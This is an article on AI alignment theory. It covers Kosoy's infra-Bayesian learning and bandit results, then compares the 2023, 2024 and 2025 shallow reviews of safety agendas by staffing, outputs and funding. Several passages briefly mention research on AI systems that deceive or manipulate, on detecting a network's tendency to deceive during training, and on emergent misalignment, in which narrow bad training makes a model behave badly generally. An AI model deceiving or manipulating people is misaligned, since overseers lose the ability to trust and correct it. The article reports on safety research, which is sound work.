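The learner's set must contain the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. The learner is overconfident if it breaks the first rule and underconfident if it breaks the second.

Underconfidence is harder to correct than overconfidence, because the learner may never find out about it. Suppose there are n words. The label is always 1 after one special word and can be 0 or 1 after any other, but the learner doesn't know which word is special. If it predicts "0 or 1" after the special word, it is wrong every time, but it only ever sees a 1, which is consistent with its prediction. The safer policy is to predict 1 after each word until a 0 follows it. Each mistake then rules out one word, so the learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes,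 and no policy can guarantee fewer. With 1,024 words, the limit is 1,023 mistakes. If each hypothesis gave a single label for every situation, a good learner would make at most 10.

In the classical theory, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous predictions add one more possibility, growth of roughly √N. The same three rates occur in "apple tasting", an older problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it eats it. She showed how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one, which explains the match.

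This is the most complete of the new results, since it covers every class of hypotheses with a finite set of labels. It also fits Kosoy's original example of a half-predictable sequence of bits, because a hypothesis can allow only 0 in the even positions and either bit in the odd ones. But the learner only makes predictions, without taking actions or earning rewards, so the result doesn't directly apply to how an agent would behave.

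### What a computer could run

None of the regret bounds from 2024 and 2025 came with a fast algorithm. A learner that needs few rounds but an enormous amount of computation in each is of little practical use. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a version of the linear problem that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In this version, the possible arms form a multidimensional ball, and so do the possible outcomes.

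Their first algorithm keeps a record, in the shape of an ellipsoid, of the combinations of arm and average outcome that the environment seems able to produce. It plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. If the record contains no possible outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst recorded outcome is best.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. If not, leave it alone.

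The learner never has to identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary could do something harmful but never does, the learner loses nothing by not knowing about it. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few, and each block with an enlargement adds at most about n to the regret, where n is the number of rounds in a block. In each remaining block, the average of the n noisy outcomes is off by around 1/√n per round, which adds about √n to the regret in total. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, there are 100 blocks that each add about 100, so the regret is on the order of 10,000.

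A second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes look suspicious instead of waiting for all n rounds. This reduces the regret to around √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have regret of that order.

Small changes to the problem make it much harder:

| Possible arms | Possible outcomes | Constraints | Fast learner? |
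|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | yes |
| simplex | ball | linear | yes, with an existing algorithm |
| polytope with many faces | ball | linear | no, NP-hard |
| ball | simplex | linear | no, NP-hard |
| ball | ball | products of arm, outcome and hypothesis | no, NP-hard |

NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The fourth row is the most discouraging because its hard case is a very ordinary one. A simplex is the shape formed by all the ways of dividing probability among a finite list of outcomes, such as red, green and blue balls. In the three hard cases, choosing the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which choosing is easy but learning is still hard.

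Hardness results of this kind concern the worst instances, so a learner might still do well on most of the problems it meets. But infra-Bayesianism is attractive because of its guarantees, and a method that only usually works loses some of that appeal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over ordinary agents in the worst case. That advantage doesn't show how much performance infra-Bayesian agents give up on average.

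### What Kosoy still wants to build

Kosoy's funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists three areas of current work. One is a theory of how learners exploit the way real-world patterns are built out of simpler ones, which might also explain why deep learning generalises so well. Another concerns agents that reason about their own thinking, which could help them avoid traps, or irreversible mistakes.

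The third is how several learning agents interact. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice adopts such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false, and the usual guarantees for his learning no longer apply. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Kosoy hopes that partial hypotheses will avoid it, since Bob could then hold true beliefs about Alice's strategy even if he couldn't describe it completely.

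This work is meant to support an alignment proposal, but the new theorems are still far from one. Kosoy's preferred candidate is still PreDCA, which she renamed Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The recent bounds do not involve physicalism, the monotonicity principle or inferring what people value, so they do not address the objections to those parts of the programme.

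In a 2025 discussion on *abramdemski's Shortform*, Abram Demski suggested a more direct use, scaling up infra-Bayesianism as a safer technology that AI companies could switch to. Cole Wyeth expected that any version able to compete with language models would just be a way of fine-tuning them to be more cautious in unfamiliar situations, and that few of the theorems would carry over. Kosoy did not consider safer language-model agents a viable route. She wanted to first create a theory of agents that engineers could use, as they use the theory of information that Claude Shannon founded, and thought it more likely than not that there were over 15 years left to do it.

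In 2022, Larsen mainly doubted that there would be enough time, and Kosoy's answer depends on a forecast that many researchers would now reject. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov gave a reason to continue even if her forecast is wrong. People could hand an unfinished agenda to AI systems capable of research, which would then have something better than their own judgement to start from. Kosoy and Pathak have already done this on a small scale. They proved most of the hardness results and the weaker regret bound themselves, then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T.

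## Which agendas grew, shrank or vanished between the 2023 and 2025 reviews

Kosoy, Wentworth and ARC were still publishing in 2025, but shard theory no longer had an entry in the reviews. Comparing the three shallow reviews entry by entry shows how common each outcome was. The reviews are fairly good evidence of which theoretical agendas survived, but poor evidence of how fast any grew.

### The figures

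The table combines Leech's 2023 edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and Arb Research's 2025 edition. Cells with three values list them in the order 2023, 2024 and 2025. A dash means the agenda had no entry of its own that year. The question marks are the reviewers'. A link to a collection of posts counts as one output. Among the funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and EA Funds make grants, Manifund is a funding platform and MATS trains new alignment researchers.

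| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs | Funders named | Resources, 2023 edition | Announced funding for 2023–4, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 / 6 | MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures, Lightspeed, EA Funds, SFF, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving | not given | $123,000 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? / 1–10 / 1–10 | 1 / 3 / 10 | EA Funds | not given | not given |
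| Shard theory, then its descendants | 4 / 1–10 / – | none itemised / 3 / – | Open Philanthropy (through MATS), EA Funds, Manifund | not given | over $581,458 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | not given / 1–10 / 1–10 | 0 / 5 / 5 | Future of Life Institute, SFF | not given | $1.7 million |
| Extracting latent knowledge | – / – / 20–40 | – / – / 9 | Open Philanthropy, Anthropic, US National Science Foundation | – | – |
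| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | 3? / 1–10 / – | 1 / 1 / – | SFF | over $438,000 | $55,000 |
| Boundaries | 1 / 0.5 / – | 1 / 1 / – | Foresight, a private donor | under $100,000 | not given |
| Cognitive emulation | 11? / 1–10 / – | 0 / 2 / 0 | Plural Platform, Metaplanet and others | millions of dollars | not given |
| Hierarchical agency | 4 / 1–10 / – | 2 / 5 / – | SFF | $425,000? | not given |
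| Causal incentives | 4–8 / 1–10 / – | 4 / 2 / – | EA Funds, Manifund, Google DeepMind | not given | not given |
| Singular learning theory | 10 / 10+? / 10–50 | 2 / 4 / 14 | Manifund, SFF, EA Funds | $145,000 | $700,050 |
| Computational mechanics | – / 1–10 / – | – / 2 / – | SFF | – | $74,000 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5? and 1?? / 10–50 / 10–100 | 2 / 3 / 5 | ARIA, Open Philanthropy, SFF, Manifund, Mila | roughly £50 million | over $10 million |
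| Asymptotic guarantees | – / – / 5–10 | – / – / 4 | UK AI Security Institute | – | – |

In 2023 Leech covered eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments and mechanistic anomaly detection in a single entry. In 2025 Arb Research listed "Extracting latent knowledge" under interpretability, with 20–40 FTEs, and ARC's heuristic arguments under theory, with 1–10. On these estimates, the part of ARC's original problem that other researchers turned into experiments had at least twice as many FTEs as the part ARC kept working on.

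The two columns of funding figures can't show whether an agenda's funding was cut. Leech gave each agenda's total resources, while the 2024 reviewers looked for publicly announced grants over two years. QACI's figure drops from over $438,000 to $55,000, but the second period also covers 2023, so the reviewers must have counted different things. Public records also seem to miss a lot of money. Kosoy's agenda had about five person-years of work in 2023 and 2024, so its $123,000 comes to less than $25,000 per person-year. Arb Research did not collate funding figures.

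### Why the estimates cannot show growth

Arb Research put the whole field's growth at around 20% a year, without explaining how it got the figure. An agenda that began with two people and grew at that rate would take almost nine years to exceed ten. Its estimate would stay at "1–10" until then, as would the estimate for an agenda that shrank from ten people to one. Shard theory's change from "4" to "1–10" therefore doesn't show whether it gained or lost people.

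Even large changes in the estimates can be misleading. For the mainstream practice of adjusting a model's outputs after its initial training, the reviewers estimated about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. Half of these people are very unlikely to have left in a year when AI companies were expanding. It is more likely that the later team defined the category differently or guessed more cautiously.

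The lists of names are slightly more informative. Leech named one person under natural abstractions, and the next two editions named four and then five. Kosoy's agenda went from one name to two and then three. ARC's went from two to six, then fell to five because Matolcsi had left. Christiano is missing from ARC's list in 2024, when the reviewers recorded him as being at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Each list is headed "Some names", and a person on it may spend only a little time on the agenda. Still, the lists suggest that the main theoretical agendas grew slowly from a very small base.

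A missing entry can also be an oversight. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces human social instincts and whether AI systems could have something similar, was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 edition when it came out. He pointed this out in a comment, linking to his plans for the coming year, and the reviewers added him. A researcher who works alone and doesn't read the comments could easily drop off the list while working as hard as before. Shard theory, QACI and boundaries have been absent from only one edition so far.

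### A longer list and a smaller share

The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023. Growth in the field probably explains a small part of the increase, and a more thorough search explains most of it. If the number of links had grown by 20% a year, it would have reached only about 290. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research collected every paper by about 120 safety researchers, and every arXiv preprint whose title or abstract included terms such as "AI alignment".

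The four main theoretical agendas (Kosoy's, Wentworth's, ARC's and shard theory) had 15 listed outputs in 2024 and 21 in 2025, an increase of 40%. The total number of links grew by more than 160%, so the four agendas' share of the list fell from about 5% to under 3%. Some of the fall is due to the method, because a search of academic papers finds experiments more easily than theory posted on forums.

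Other agendas were far larger. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components that people can interpret, had 44 outputs in 2025. Its estimate rose from 10–50 FTEs to 50–100, one of the few changes that are hard to attribute to the width of the estimate ranges. The three main theoretical agendas that still had entries in 2025 had an estimated 5 to 23 FTEs in total.

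These figures stop at 30 November 2025, the end of the period Arb Research covered, so they leave out ARC's and Kosoy's work in 2026. Arb Research was already considering a continuously updated list because it expected the field to outgrow an annual one made by hand.

### Agendas that dropped out

Tamsin Leake wanted QACI's goal to be purely mathematical because an AI system's concepts, and any goal expressed in them, may change as it learns. She planned to start with a goal that would make even a computer with unlimited power act well, then design a limited AI system that could pursue this goal well enough. The only output listed in the 2024 edition was a post about priors, the beliefs a system starts with. Arb Research mentions neither QACI nor Leake in the 2025 edition.

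Chris Lakin and others working on the boundaries agenda hoped to capture one part of morality by formally defining where an agent ends, since many ways of harming people involve crossing such a boundary. Lakin worked on it full-time in 2023, but the next edition listed the whole agenda at half an FTE, the only clear decline in the table. The agenda's three best-known people still appear in the 2025 review, Lakin and Andrew Critch in a section on systems of many agents and David Dalrymple under guaranteed safe AI.

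Cognitive emulation was a plan by Conjecture, a for-profit company, to build AI systems that partly imitate human reasoning. Conjecture expected that a system using human-like shortcuts would avoid extreme behaviour by default. It later called the agenda "Cognitive Software" and began work on a programming language for writing the steps of such reasoning explicitly. Arb Research lists Conjecture among organisations that are active but published no technical safety work that year. The agenda was always closer to engineering than to theory, and a company may have commercial reasons not to publish.

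Three even smaller projects that Leech listed in 2023 have no entry in 2024 or 2025. The first had two people trying to define disempowerment, with $60,300 in funding. The second had one person studying AI systems whose predictions influence the events they predict, with $33,200. The third had begun as an attempt to characterise the sharp left turn, Soares's scenario in which an AI system's abilities outrun its alignment, and its only listed output was a postmortem.

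### Agendas that merged or moved

Jan Kulveit's group hoped that its models of hierarchical agency would show, among other things, how to stop a larger agent, such as a company, from eliminating its human-friendly parts. The 2025 edition has no entry under that name, but lists Kulveit under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", with about 10 FTEs, and "Aligning what?", with 5–10. Both belong to a category that Leech added to reflect a growing interest in systems of many agents. He called the category "sprawling" in his editorial, *AI in 2025* (2025). The topic has attracted more people, but much of the work in the new category consists of experiments on how language models interact or essays about institutions, so its growth is weak evidence that Kulveit's formal models caught on.

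Causal incentives is a more extreme example of work that continued without an entry. Its researchers draw diagrams of cause and effect to find out when an AI system has a reason to deceive or manipulate someone, so that designers can remove the reason. The 2025 edition lists the group only as one of Google DeepMind's safety teams. It includes three papers by people from the earlier entries, but none is in the theory section. The paper on incentives is under control, the one on the goal-directedness of language models is under capability evaluations, and the one on what agents believe about each other's beliefs is under the theory of multiple AIs.

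Computational mechanics, the study of what a system must track to predict the future, first appears in the 2024 review. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex to apply it to neural networks. They reported that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent an ideal predictor's changing beliefs as geometric patterns in their internal activity. In the 2025 review their work is part of "Representation structure and geometry", which has 10–50 FTEs and 13 outputs, at least three of them with Riechers or Shai as an author. The agenda is doing well, but most of the people in the larger entry probably came from elsewhere.

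### Agendas that grew

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The research group Timaeus uses it to detect when a network forms a new internal structure during training. The group hopes to catch a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive as it develops, since removing it afterwards may be hopeless. The reviews listed two outputs for the agenda, then four, then 14. The 2025 entry also covered "learning dynamics" in general and included work by people outside the group, so the last jump overstates how much Timaeus grew. Funding is better evidence of growth. It was $145,000 in the first edition and $700,050 in the second, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

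Guaranteed safe AI began as two entries. In one, Dalrymple proposed that AI systems help build a detailed mathematical model of the world, from which people would choose the outcomes they want. An AI system's plan would need a formal check against that model before anyone carried it out. In the other, Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed requiring proofs that an AI system's actions are safe. Leech wrote that he hoped the two would merge, and the 2024 edition treats them as one agenda with several teams.

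Dalrymple's agenda, guaranteed safe AI, had far more money than any other theoretical agenda, mainly because the British government supported it through ARIA. But the staff estimate for 2025, 10–100 FTEs, is too wide to show whether it grew after 2024. Arb Research also gave a separate entry to "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's proposal for systems that explain the world without acting in it, which had previously been part of guaranteed safe AI. According to the reviewers, guaranteed safe AI requires a solution to the problem of ontology but not to ELK. A proof about a model of the world is useful only if the "person" in the model corresponds to actual people, so Dalrymple's agenda depends on the same question as Wentworth's.

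The UK AI Security Institute's asymptotic guarantees are new in 2025. Its researchers suspect that formally verifying an AI system may be too hard, so they try to prove that a safety process would work in the limit, given good enough human data, enough training and a large enough network. Such a proof would strengthen a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. One example is based on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. A guarantee in the limit has the same weakness as Wentworth's early theorems, since it does not show how much data and training would be enough.

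### Two years of turnover

The theory section of Leech's 2023 edition summarises 18 agendas, including several that are not in the table. They had the following outcomes by 2025:

| Outcome | Number | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Still has an entry, sometimes a merged one | 6 | learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, ARC's work, formal models of power-seeking, the two parts of guaranteed safe AI |
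| Continues inside another entry | 4 | hierarchical agency, causal incentives, two agendas on cooperation between AI systems |
| Active without public output | 1 | cognitive emulation |
| No entry | 7 | shard theory, QACI, boundaries, disempowerment, self-influencing predictions, the sharp left turn project, measures of optimisation |

Leech wrote that the field's active agendas changed completely in the five years before his review, and he guessed that a couple of the agendas on his list would survive to 2028. At least six of the theoretical ones lasted two years, so his guess looks reasonable and perhaps a little pessimistic.

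### The graveyards

Leech's 2023 list of 17 ideas that seemed to be dead appeared in both the review and *Appendices to the live agendas*. About half are listed with something that replaced or absorbed them. For example, research on limiting an AI system's side effects became research on making it averse to power. The list gives no successor for others, such as MIRI's logical inductors (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet) and quantilizers (AI systems that choose at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest).

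An idea on the list may still be active. "Debate" was listed because researchers had started using other names for it, but it had its own entry again in 2025 and is part of the case for asymptotic guarantees. *Appendices to the live agendas* gives QACI as the successor to HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with help from copies of the same process, but QACI disappeared from the reviews two years later.

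The 2024 graveyard lists mostly institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two OpenAI teams and MIRI's agent foundations team, with a note that some of the MIRI researchers continue to work on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 edition has an entry for agent foundations, with ten outputs, and another for research on how an agent could modify itself without changing its goals. Both entries list Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI. After MIRI's programme ended, a loose group of individuals continued the work, which is how most of the agendas outside MIRI had always operated.

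Arb Research's graveyard for 2025 lists only half of Meta's FAIR laboratory and an agenda on the science of evaluations. It omits QACI and boundaries, although both had just lost their entries, and shard theory, although Turner himself commented on the edition. So for theoretical work, the series no longer keeps the record of abandoned ideas that Leech wanted. Readers have to compare editions to notice that these agendas are gone, and the comparison doesn't explain why they were dropped.

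### Why some lasted and others did not

Funding explains the growth of agendas better than their disappearance. Guaranteed safe AI and asymptotic guarantees each began or expanded with government funding, and Timaeus grew as its grants did. But QACI had more money in 2023 than most small agendas, Conjecture had millions, and neither has an entry in the 2025 review. Kosoy's agenda survived with little announced funding. It is also hard to tell whether funding caused growth, because funders give more to research that already seems to be going well.

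Funders' interests may also have mattered. Some researchers, looking back, complain that a single large funder, Open Philanthropy, favoured a style of research quite different from that of the field's founders. In 2024 it supported many experimental agendas but was not among the listed funders of natural abstractions, ARC, QACI or Kosoy's agenda, which relied on smaller grant-makers. By 2025, renamed Coefficient Giving, it had joined Kosoy's funders. The 2024 pattern fits the complaint, but the later support for Kosoy suggests that the funder was not opposed to theory in principle.

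Expectations about AI progress probably drew people away too. Arb Research recorded that leaders at two of the five large Western laboratories expected AI to do all AI research by March 2028. A newcomer who believes them has little reason to start on mathematics that may need a decade. According to the 2024 review, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made AI governance its top recommendation that year, after four years of recommending technical safety. But short timelines should hurt all slow research, and Kosoy's agenda, perhaps the slowest, kept its three FTEs. Kosoy herself expects to have more time than most of the field expects. Timelines may therefore affect who joins an agenda more than whether its founder stays.

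The number of people matters mainly because so many agendas depended on one or two. Kosoy, Wentworth and Byrnes each kept working on an agenda that began very small, and all three agendas still have entries. Turner moved on to experiments and Lakin to multi-agent systems, and the agendas they had led lost their entries. Size mattered less, as cognitive emulation had an estimated 11 FTEs in 2023 and Kosoy's agenda had two. With so few cases this is only a pattern, but whether the lead researcher stayed fits the record better than funding or timelines do. It also suggests that an agenda can vanish without anyone having refuted it.

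A lack of feedback may explain why so few people joined. Singular learning theory, computational mechanics and latent knowledge all attracted more researchers once there were experiments to run on trained networks. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, is an even clearer case. It had no entry in the 2024 review but had 17 outputs and 10–50 FTEs in the 2025 review. Students can replicate such a result in weeks, whereas new contributors to infra-Bayesianism must first learn a difficult theory and may never find out whether it applies to real systems.

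This explanation has two problems. Experiments produce papers quickly and reviewers count papers, so experimental agendas would appear to grow faster than theoretical ones even if both gained people at the same rate. Experimental projects also don't always survive. Kulveit's group had four FTEs on experiments with interacting language models in 2023, and that project was listed in the graveyard a year later, while the group's theoretical work still had an entry.

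Researchers disagree about whether it is a loss that so little theoretical work is done. Defenders of theory argue that hardly anyone has seriously tried to find a theory of intelligence as simple and powerful as those in physics, and that the effort is tiny compared with the work on improving deep learning. Sceptics answer that intelligence may be too complicated for such a theory, or that working systems have to come first, as the steam engine came before much of thermodynamics. One early contributor to MIRI's style of mathematics now finds it enjoyable but sees little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are building.

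Singular learning theory and computational mechanics grew between the 2023 and 2025 reviews. Enthusiasts for experimental safety research cite both as evidence of progress, while defenders of theory point out that both started as mathematics and owe little to mainstream work on training language models. The record partly supports each side, because the mathematics came first in both cases and most of the growth came after researchers applied it to real networks. Natural abstractions has had candidate experiments since 2023, so it could still follow the same path. It is harder to see what the equivalent experiments would be for Kosoy's agenda, whose theorems describe agents that nobody has built.
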